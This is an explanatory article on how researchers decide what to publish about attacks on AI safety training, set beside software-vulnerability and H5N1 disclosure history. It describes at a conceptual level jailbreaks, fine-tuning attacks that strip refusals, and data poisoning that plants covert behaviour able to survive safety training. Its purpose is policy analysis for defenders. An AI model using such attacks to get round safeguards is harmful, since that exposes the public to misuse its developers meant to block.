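# Disclosure norms for publishing attacks on alignment training methods

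## What these attacks are and what a researcher can release

Disclosure norms are the customs and written rules by which researchers decide what to publish about a security flaw and whom to tell first. Some of the flaws AI researchers find are ways to undo or bypass a model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. A chatbot that normally refuses to help with a chemical weapon may help after such an attack. Researchers look for these flaws partly because developers can't fix flaws they don't know about, and partly because customers and governments want to know how far they can rely on a developer's safety measures. But a paper with enough detail to convince sceptics that an attack works may also enable readers to carry it out.

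### How safety training works and why it fails

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or "weights", which are numbers adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio over weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but does not consistently refuse any kind of request. In post-training, developers refine the model with far less material. They give it sample answers to imitate, have people rate its answers, and reward the kinds of answers people prefer. Most safety training happens at this stage. Many developers also put filters around the finished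 model to block harmful requests or answers. A "safeguard" is any measure against misuse, including safety training and filters.

So a model learns to refuse late in training, and from comparatively little data. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that, as a result, later training or a different way of prompting may shift this behaviour. Some researchers go further and suspect that post-training changes what a model will say more than what it knows, an idea called the shallow alignment hypothesis. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) treats this hypothesis as more or less settled, citing experiments in which a little further training broke a model's refusals. It also cites a theoretical argument that further training erodes what a model learned from a small dataset faster than what it learned from a large one. Safety data are tiny beside pre-training data, so further training tends to move a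 model back towards its earlier behaviour.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings but does not show that post-training leaves reasoning untouched everywhere. That caution seems right. Even this weaker claim is a problem for anyone hoping to repair a flaw, because a fix may stop one attack without removing the model's capacity to give the harmful answer.

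Attackers can get round safety training for a simpler reason, which is that a model can refuse a request in every form its training covered and still answer it in a form the training missed. Developers collect successful attacks and train their models to resist them, and attackers then look for new ones. Safeguards are improving, but as of December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a way past them in every system it tested, as UKTN reported in *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

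### Three kinds of attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on AI systems by what the attacker controls, which is the most useful way to distinguish attacks on alignment training.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing the model. It requires only the ability to send prompts, which anyone with an account has. Most jailbreaks work for some requests and fail for others, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that researchers have found universal jailbreaks even in the most advanced models.

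In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains a model further in a way that weakens or removes its safety training. People who have downloaded a model can do this on their own computers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that companies such as OpenAI also let customers upload data and fine-tune models that stay on the company's servers. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, which manipulate the input, from fine-tuning attacks, which manipulate the parameters. Because the parameters change, the harmful behaviour stays in the model, and later users can elicit it without a jailbreak. Customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data sometimes erode its refusals by accident.

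In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants material in the training data, or in a source from which the developer collects it, so that the trained model misbehaves. Developers gather much of their data from the public internet, so an attacker has many places to plant material and may do so long before the model exists. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the planted behaviour can be covert and can survive later safety training.

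### Who can fix the flaw

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can change it for everyone at any time. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint publication by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open-weight release as one-directional because a developer can open a hosted model later but cannot close an open one. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it helps only where people choose to install it. Websites that distribute models can remove a dangerous one, which deters casual users but does not affect the copies people already have.

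| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The developer can block it for all users | The developer can harden the next version; old copies stay vulnerable |
| Fine-tuning attack | The developer can screen customers' training data or close the fine-tuning service | Nobody can prevent it on a downloaded copy |
| Data poisoning | The developer can withdraw the model, clean the data and retrain | The developer can clean the data for the next version; old copies keep the planted behaviour |

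*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only several months behind the best hosted ones. An attacker may also be able to study an open-weight model at leisure to find weaknesses in a similar hosted one.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well attacks can be fixed, even on a hosted model. Barton-Cooper, who works at the research programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the safety non-profit FAR.AI, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a brief for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, were less hopeful about machine learning in general. They write that a patch often fixes only part of the vulnerability, and that it costs money or reduces performance. Both views can be true, because blocking one known jailbreak is much easier than removing the weakness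 behind it.

### What there is to release

Researchers can usually publish some parts of a finding and withhold others. These parts are the fact that an attack exists, its success rates, a description of the method, the code, the prompts or data, and, for some attacks, the altered model weights.

A researcher who discloses only that an attack works warns users but also lets attackers know that they can find it by searching. That claim alone won't persuade anyone who doubts it. Success rates are stronger evidence, because the same prompt may work once and fail the next time. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that a claimed flaw in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity, so a single screenshot is not enough.

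Benchmark scores alone can help attackers. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and found that known jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the smaller models but fell for three of the larger ones. A breakdown by model and topic would help buyers, but it would also show attackers which models are most vulnerable. For weapons of mass harm, Maple and colleagues publish only a figure pooled over all eight models and don't expect to break it down further. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each model once they can include proper margins of error, because child-safety experts advised them that these results would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

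A description of the method can range from the name of a broad category to step-by-step instructions. Code carries out those steps, which saves work for a colleague repeating the experiment and for a criminal who could not have written it. Prompts and data include the text of a jailbreak, or the examples that a fine-tuning or poisoning attack feeds to a model. Releasing them lets others test the claim directly. But they soon stop being a reliable test, because a developer can train a model on the published prompts and score well without making it more robust. Maple and colleagues give this as a separate reason for keeping theirs private.

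Altered weights are a ready-to-use model that no longer refuses. Only attacks that change the model produce them, so a jailbreak does not. Using them requires no understanding of the attack, and one person's upload can supply many others.

### One finding, six ways to disclose it

*Disclosure Choices*, guidance from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, reduces much of the decision to one question: "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The answers can differ widely, as an invented case shows. On 1 March, a university team finds a universal jailbreak that works on Alder, a hosted model, and on Birch, an open-weight model from another company.

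Under full disclosure, the team publishes the flaw in detail without waiting for a fix. The paper, prompts and code go online on 2 March, and both developers, other researchers, the press and criminals all get access the same morning. Supporters argue that users can protect themselves at once and press the developer to act, and that outsiders can confirm the result. Alder's developer has to build its fix while the attack circulates.

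Under coordinated disclosure, the team first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes later, usually by an agreed date. Software researchers have long worked with such deadlines. Here both companies receive the full prompts on 2 March and agree to publication on 1 June, after a three-month embargo. Alder's developer blocks the jailbreak in April and the team confirms that the block holds, so the attack no longer works on Alder when it is published in June. The embargo helps much less with Birch. Its developer can have a better version ready for June, but every copy that people downloaded earlier and never replaced remains as vulnerable as before.

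In partial publication, the team never releases some of its work. It might publish the existence of the jailbreak, its success rates and a general description, but withhold the prompts and code. Everyone then knows that both models are vulnerable, but an attacker has to reconstruct the rest, which may take a skilled one a week or a year. The team still has to decide whether to tell the companies before publishing. *ADVERSA* (2026), for example, omits the prompts that succeeded against three companies' hosted models. The companies were not notified before publication, on the ground that the general techniques were already public.

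In a staged release, the team publishes the pieces in steps and leaves time between them to observe the effects. It could publish the success rates in March, a description of the method in June and the code in December. If signs of misuse appear after any step, the team can stop, but it cannot undo what it has already released.

Gated access limits the sensitive material to vetted people. For example, the public might see only a summary, while a researcher at another university could get the attack prompts, under conditions, after showing who she is and what she wants to test. MLCommons works this way. It reserves its attack prompts and scoring records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed its attack code. Gated access depends on good vetting, and it fails if one recipient leaks the material.

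The team can also withhold the finding, either by telling nobody or by telling the two companies in confidence and never publishing. If it tells nobody, Alder stays vulnerable to anyone who finds the same jailbreak in May. If it tells only the companies, Alder may get its fix, but Birch's users never learn that they should replace their copies. CERT/CC notes that data on the outcomes of withholding are hard to get because withheld flaws are by definition hidden.

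### Checking the result without arming the attacker

Research on these attacks is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. Publishing it creates an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information, so accuracy does not make publication safer. Other people must be able to check the findings and build defences, but attackers should gain as little as possible.

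These aims are hard to reconcile because checkers, defenders and attackers often want the same material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train a model against it. Lohn and Hoffman urged researchers to include working demonstrations more often, because the owner of a machine-learning system can often tell whether it has a flaw only by trying the attack. They thought the risk was low, since attacks that worked in the laboratory tended to fail outside it. They wrote in March 2022, before the first widely used chatbots. In 2026, Maple and colleagues argued that exact jailbreak prompts and reusable templates do make misuse easier.

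Much of that disagreement is about how much work it takes to carry out an attack after reading about it, which varies from one attack to the next. Maple and colleagues ask whether a release merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They also consider how severe the weakness is, whether it carries over to other models, how easily an attacker could use it at scale, and whether anyone can patch it. Because nobody can take back published results, they treat each decision to release as final and judge every item by the worst harm it could realistically do rather than the harm they expect.

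## Software flaws and the rule of notice with a deadline

Computer security researchers were debating what to publish decades before anyone tried to jailbreak a chatbot, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their vocabulary for disclosure from them. After more than a decade, the security field settled on coordinated disclosure with a deadline. Researchers now usually notify the vendor privately first, and the details become public after the deadline whether or not a fix is ready.

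### From private reports to public mailing lists

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the "Internet worm", brought much of the early internet to a halt. Administrators fought it separately, which led to duplicated work and conflicting solutions, according to FIRST, an association of response teams formed soon afterwards. Sun Microsystems published a fix within five days, but US government auditors found several vendors still without patches almost a month later, according to Make Tech Easier. More than 75 researchers and administrators met on 8 November and agreed that the network needed one place to send reports and collect solutions. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) took on that role within weeks.

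In its early years, CERT/CC passed reports to vendors in confidence and told the public only once there was a fix. Vendors therefore controlled the timing, and they lost little by putting a report aside, since customers could not complain about a flaw they had never heard of. According to LinuxSecurity's *The pros and cons of posting vulnerabilities*, attackers and a few experts knew about the flaws, while most administrators did not and rarely patched them.

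Public mailing lists ended this by letting anyone post a flaw in detail on the day they found it. BugTraq started in 1993, and Full Disclosure came later. The lists' founders wanted to give administrators early information, according to eWeek's *When to Shed Light*, but publicity also embarrassed vendors into acting. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of 1990s hackers, adds that publishing openly helped hackers win acceptance as employable security experts.

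Criminals and vandals could read the lists as well. In *Security Disclosures*, Martin (2000) described security professionals who blamed published attack tools for the "script kiddie", an unskilled vandal who defaces websites with someone else's program. Martin thought the evidence supported them, and compared records of defaced websites with the BugTraq archive to show it. Defenders of full disclosure answered that administrators secure their sites best by learning to break into them, as in *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*.

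In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a compromise, which O'Reilly's *CERT's Current Process* describes as a controversial policy of releasing flaws to the public. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch is available. It may publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing an established standard. The vendor has time to prepare a patch and can negotiate the date, but it cannot prevent publication.

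Two international standards later set out the vendor's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it checks and repairs the flaw internally. CERT/CC has adapted ISO/IEC 30111 into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. Deployment comes last because a published fix protects only the people who install it.

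### Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. For over a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019) calls the results unimpressive: many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. These delays mattered more because the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the same flaws. It therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

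Google has changed the terms several times since. In February 2015 it began to allow vendors 14 extra days if they committed to shipping a fix in that time. In those years the team could publish as soon as a fix came out (ITPro, *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*), so a fast vendor could leave its customers with little time to install the patch. From January 2020 the team waited the full 90 days by default, hoping for more thorough fixes and wider installation. In 2021 it added a separate 30 days for users to patch (ITPro, *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws*).

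Project Zero announced a further trial (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The team hopes this will help companies that build on other companies' software to prepare their own updates.

Google shortens the deadline from 90 days to seven when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and it has extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of computer processors, which stayed private for 216 days.

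### One disclosure from start to finish

Suppose a Project Zero researcher finds a flaw in a mail server that lets anyone on the internet read other people's messages. On 2 March she sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, a small program that triggers it, and a deadline of 31 May. A few days later Project Zero adds the product's name and the deadline to its public list.

The vendor first has to reproduce the flaw to confirm it. A researcher from outside Google whose report gets no answer can ask CERT/CC to step in. Its analysts check the report themselves and may decline even a valid one if it is minor or they are short of staff, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. If they accept it, they try to contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after the first attempt.

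After confirming the flaw, the vendor rates its severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that gives a score from 0 to 10. The score depends on whether the attack works over a network, how difficult it is, whether it requires an account or a victim's click, and how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under version 3.1, the mail flaw scores 7.5, or "high". If the attacker needed an ordinary account, it would score 6.5, or "medium". The scores help vendors decide which flaws to fix first and customers decide which patches to install first.

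The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is poorly suited to jailbreaks because it measures harm to the system under attack. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison does no such harm to the chatbot.

The vendor then writes and tests a fix. Project Zero's researchers often suggest one and check the vendor's version, because a first attempt is sometimes incomplete or introduces a new flaw. On 15 May the vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a short public notice that lists the affected versions, the severity and what to install. The researcher's full report becomes public 30 days later, on 14 June. If the vendor had no fix by 31 May and none due in the next two weeks, the report would become public that day.

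### Whether disclosure speeds up fixes or brings attacks

Vendors usually meet the deadline. Project Zero reported in July 2025 that it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws before users had a fix, so 95.5% were fixed in time. The share since February 2015 is 96.9%, which includes fixes made during a 14-day grace period after the deadline. Of the 1,927 flaws in that period, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Five years earlier, Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* gave a slightly higher rate of 97.7%.

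These figures don't show how fast the same vendors would have been without a deadline. Project Zero says one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years of reports on the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Both are the team's own examples, and the companies may have improved for other reasons.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted BugTraq, to measure how publication affected the time to a patch. Once a flaw became public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws. The effect of publication is large, although some of it may reflect differences between the flaws, since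 researchers do not choose at random which ones to publish early.

Publishing a flaw also attracts attackers. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched download records from 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited known flaws. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were disclosed, for 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected the victims. After disclosure, attacks on these flaws increased by up to 100,000 times.

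A patch can have a similar effect even when nobody publishes a report. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that patching a secret flaw caused attacks to spike and then decline, while patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. The spike probably occurs because attackers compare the old program with the new one to work out what changed, which Project Zero says they do routinely.

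Project Zero nevertheless maintains that it barely helps attackers when it publishes a flaw before a fix exists. A typical report covers only one of the flaws that a real attack must combine, and a team able to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another way in. This argument seems reasonable for operating systems and browsers, but it applies poorly to jailbreaks, because a working jailbreak prompt is often the whole attack and a reader can use it without skill.

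### AI-found flaws in 2026

The 90-day system depends on vendors being able to handle each report in time, and in 2026 AI models put that in doubt. Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, credit tools such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of unknown critical flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. By July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) acknowledged that the people who check and repair flaws were struggling to keep up.

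Some maintainers of open-source software have begun to give up on embargoes. In a security mailing list discussion that *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) continued in May, the developer Willy Tarreau recalled having predicted the end of embargoes months earlier. Tarreau now removes unneeded details from the notes accompanying a code change and releases the fix immediately. Users get the fix quickly, but removing those details may not do much to hide the flaw. Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even if the patch isn't labelled as a security fix.

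The cybersecurity policy specialist Melissa Hathaway argues in *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI* (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, June 2026) that the problem goes beyond any one vendor. Software companies spent decades shipping products quickly and leaving flaws for later, and AI is now exposing those flaws. Hathaway wants governments, vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency responders to coordinate large-scale patching and invest in automated repair before adversaries exploit the flaws that AI models can find. *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), a proposal from the security company Rapid7, similarly describes disclosure processes as designed for flaws that people found at human speed.

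It is less clear whether deadlines should be shorter or longer. If one model can find a flaw in an afternoon, an attacker's model may find it the same week, which is a reason to shorten the embargo. But a maintainer with hundreds of new reports needs longer to deal with each one. So far, US officials have considered speeding up the last step, installing the patch. Alger (2026), in *Security Experts Discuss Proposed Government Patching Deadlines*, relays a Reuters report that they might cut the time for fixing critical flaws in government systems from two or three weeks to three days. Google Project Zero has kept its 90-day deadline. Its public list, *Reporting Transparency*, gives a deadline of 28 January 2027 for flaws reported to Apple on 30 October 2026.

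New laws cover parts of the process. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a federal clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, objected that the order covers how to benchmark machine-found flaws but not how to report them to the people who can fix them. In the European Union, manufacturers have had a legal duty to report vulnerabilities since 11 September, a date listed in an earlier issue of *Policy Pulse*.

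### HAWK, a flaw in something nobody used yet

A deadline works best when one company can write a fix in a few months. Weaknesses in machine-learning systems often have no such fix, which is why Lohn and Hoffman's brief for CSET recommended informing users and their security staff as well as the vendor. Cryptography has the same problem when the weakness is in the mathematics, because correcting the code will not remove it. Two cases from 2026 show how much the right disclosure depends on whether people already rely on the flawed system.

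HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. In May 2026, NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) named it among nine candidates still under consideration as a US standard. In June, Anthropic told HAWK's designers that the model Mythos Preview had found a better attack, which ended the scheme's chances. The model had either found the attack by the time of NIST's announcement or was close to finding it.

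The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, gave the model occasional direction. The attack roughly halved the effective key size. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, it reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the intended security, but the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that longer keys would have removed HAWK's main selling point, its efficiency.

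Anthropic kept the attack private for several weeks and shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published everything at once, including a full paper and demonstration code, and notified NIST's public mailing list. According to Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), a cryptographer independently confirmed the result about five hours later, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours. Publishing the code made sense because it let outsiders check the attack within hours and HAWK had no users to endanger.

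The designers took the discovery well. One of them, Léo Ducas, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later that week. In its July post, Anthropic had already raised the harder question of what researchers should do if a model broke cryptography that is in everyday use.

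### The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI kept back

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist quantum computers. The agency explained that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat.

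In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they would move to those standards themselves in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

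The public learned that a weakness existed and what to do about it, but not where it was. This kind of partial publication is defensible because a bank can follow the advice to switch without knowing how the attack works, and an attacker who knew the method might use it before the bank had finished switching.

The rollout was messy, though. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or said whether the attack breaks them or only weakens them (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Rumours spread, and some people feared that banks were days from exposure. Anthropic had also published an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum methods on 30 November, which made the news harder to follow. Cryptocurrency prices plunged (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). An official eventually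 assured the public that there was no need to hoard food.

Withholding the details also did not stop experts from guessing them. Tsai quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded from the NSA's wording that common 256-bit elliptic-curve systems were probably broken or much weaker than expected. The companies have not confirmed this. But if Valsorda is right, skilled attackers could learn where to look from a few sentences of official advice.

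The government also wanted to limit the research itself. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography and to limit any further research to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks going back to the summer and a fear among intelligence officials that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused, and the joint statement did not announce a pause.

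*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues for caution in publishing but against slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that defenders may need time before the details of an attack on deployed systems are published. But cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can count on a discovery staying inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and she declares this commercial interest in the article.

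Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports the claim that others will find them too but doesn't settle the case against a pause. Even a six-month delay in rediscovery could matter a great deal to organisations halfway through replacing their encryption. But a pause would also mean that defenders learn less about which systems to replace first, and a rival laboratory that kept working might find out before they do.

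Replacing the encryption will not protect the encrypted messages that adversaries are already collecting in the hope of reading them later. Nobody can re-encrypt those copies, just as nobody can patch a downloaded open-weight model.

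## The bird flu papers and dual-use review in the life sciences

In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish two studies of bird flu without the details a reader would need to repeat them. Biologists fought over the request, and six months later both papers were in print in full. The board had no way to give the missing details to the scientists who needed them, and US policy has since concentrated on reviewing risky experiments before they start. AI companies faced a similar question fifteen years after this dispute, when they consulted the US government about what to reveal of broken encryption.

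### Two papers on H5N1

H5N1, a bird flu virus, was devastating flocks at the time. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that health officials feared it might mutate into a form that did. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both projects drew on a single grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research.

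Fouchier announced the result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Newspapers picked up the story, and it soon emerged that Fouchier had sent a full account to *Science*. Kawaoka had sent a paper to *Nature*.

US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both manuscripts. The board had 25 voting seats for experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement. It could advise the government but had no legal power to stop or change a paper. Its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to the review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete the methods and the specific mutations,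 and three weeks later NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) made the recommendation public. The journals could still print the general conclusions. Ingham and Hautefeuille (2011) reported in *Scientists fight back in 'mutant flu' research row* that the board was believed never to have made such a request before.

### The argument over the details

Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, based the case for redaction on the size of the possible disaster. "The worst-case scenarios here are just enormous," he said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. A flu that spread like an ordinary winter strain and killed even a small fraction of the people it infected could cause millions of deaths. The board thought the benefits of publishing the methods were modest, so on this view even a low probability of misuse outweighed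 them. Its members also worried, though less at first, that other laboratories would repeat the experiments and let the virus escape.

Many virologists called the request censorship. The virologist Vincent Racaniello, whose argument Zimmer (2011) published, thought the field would lose its best chance of understanding how H5N1 spreads, because the best experiments often come from unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem. A list of approved readers would tend to leave those scientists out. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that the altered virus was sensitive to antiviral drugs and to some candidate vaccines, and that knowledge of it could speed up new treatments. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* noted that Alberts did not explain how anyone had established this.

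Supporters of publication also thought that health workers who knew which mutations to look for might notice a dangerous strain in poultry before it reached people. That depended on countries testing samples quickly enough to act on the results, which many could not do in 2011.

Neither side could reliably quantify the risk or the benefit. Racaniello's argument about unknown scientists seems weaker for H5N1 than for most subjects, because few laboratories could handle the virus safely. Sharing the details only with those laboratories would have hindered science relatively little, if someone had been able to deliver them.

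### Why nobody could deliver the missing pages

Keim explained that the board still wanted people with a legitimate need to know to get the details. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to publish redacted papers in March 2012 and give authorised researchers the rest. Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to prepare a shortened version. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said in Canadian Poultry's *The U.S. Asks Journals Not to Publish Avian Influenza Studies* that flu researchers had to have the full details, and that the journal was discussing how to arrange it. *Science* went further. Alberts said in a statement, carried in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*, that the journal's response would depend heavily on a written, transparent government plan to supply the omitted material to every responsible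 scientist who asked for it.

No plan existed for sharing the full text of the bird flu papers only with responsible researchers. Someone would have had to decide who counted as responsible, check applicants from dozens of countries, bind them to secrecy and answer for any leak. No institution had that job, and the US government was badly placed to take it on. If an agency held the text, people could request it under freedom-of-information law. If the government classified it, most foreign researchers would lose access, even though a Dutch team had written one of the papers. Export rules were also a problem, because they generally exempt published science but can apply to technical details sent privately to selected foreigners.

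The papers also raised the question of what other countries were owed. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs an arrangement under which countries share flu samples and receive help such as vaccines in return. In a statement of 30 December 2011, listed in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the WHO warned that the new research could undermine this arrangement. Fouchier's team had started from a virus collected in Indonesia, so Indonesian officials could reasonably have asked why they needed American approval to read the results.

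In January 2012, about 40 flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to this kind of experiment to give governments time to discuss it. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the halt lasted about a year. The halt could prevent new results but did not affect the two finished manuscripts, which referees and colleagues had already read.

The WHO brought 22 experts to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Most were flu specialists, and critics complained that the group included too few security specialists. The experts preferred to publish the full papers after a delay rather than redacted versions soon. They saw public health value in the complete results and concluded that nobody could set up a working system of restricted access in the time available. They also recommended extending the halt on experiments.

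### The second votes and the Dutch licence

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after further scientific review and revision (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012).

Some of the change came from better information. The revised Fouchier paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, which few people had understood from the talk in Malta. The board explained in its public statement, NSABB (2012), that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence had strengthened the case for using the mutations in disease surveillance. Some of the change probably came from the lack of an alternative, since by March everyone knew that a recommendation to redact would leave vaccine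 researchers without the details indefinitely. Michael Osterholm, a board member, also complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The second votes are therefore weak evidence that the first one was a mistake.

The Dutch government then required Fouchier to get an export licence for his manuscript, because *Science* is an American journal. It relied on a European Union law that requires a licence to export certain goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Fouchier argued that the law exempts basic research, but he applied under protest and received the licence in late April. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether such a paper needs a licence. Export control was the only legal power that any government used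 over publication during the dispute.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Two years later, Susan Ehrlich, a retired Arizona appeals judge, wrote that there was still no consensus on how to oversee this kind of research (Ehrlich 2014, in *H5N1*).

### US rules since 2012

By the time a manuscript reaches an editor, the experiment is over and many people know the result. Later US policy therefore focused mostly on review before the work begins, when a reviewer can change an experiment or refuse to fund it. Successive policies have assigned this review to different people.

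| Rule | Who reviews | When | Power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | The federal agency that funds the work | Before and during the project | It can ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or end the funding |
| 2014 policy | The research institution's own committee, reporting to the agency | Before and during the project | It can agree a plan for communicating the results |
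| 2017 framework | A panel in the funding department | Before funding | It can recommend conditions on the grant |
| 2024 policy | The institution, plus a department-level panel for the riskiest work | Before funding and during the project | It can include communication in the risk plan; journals receive only recommendations |
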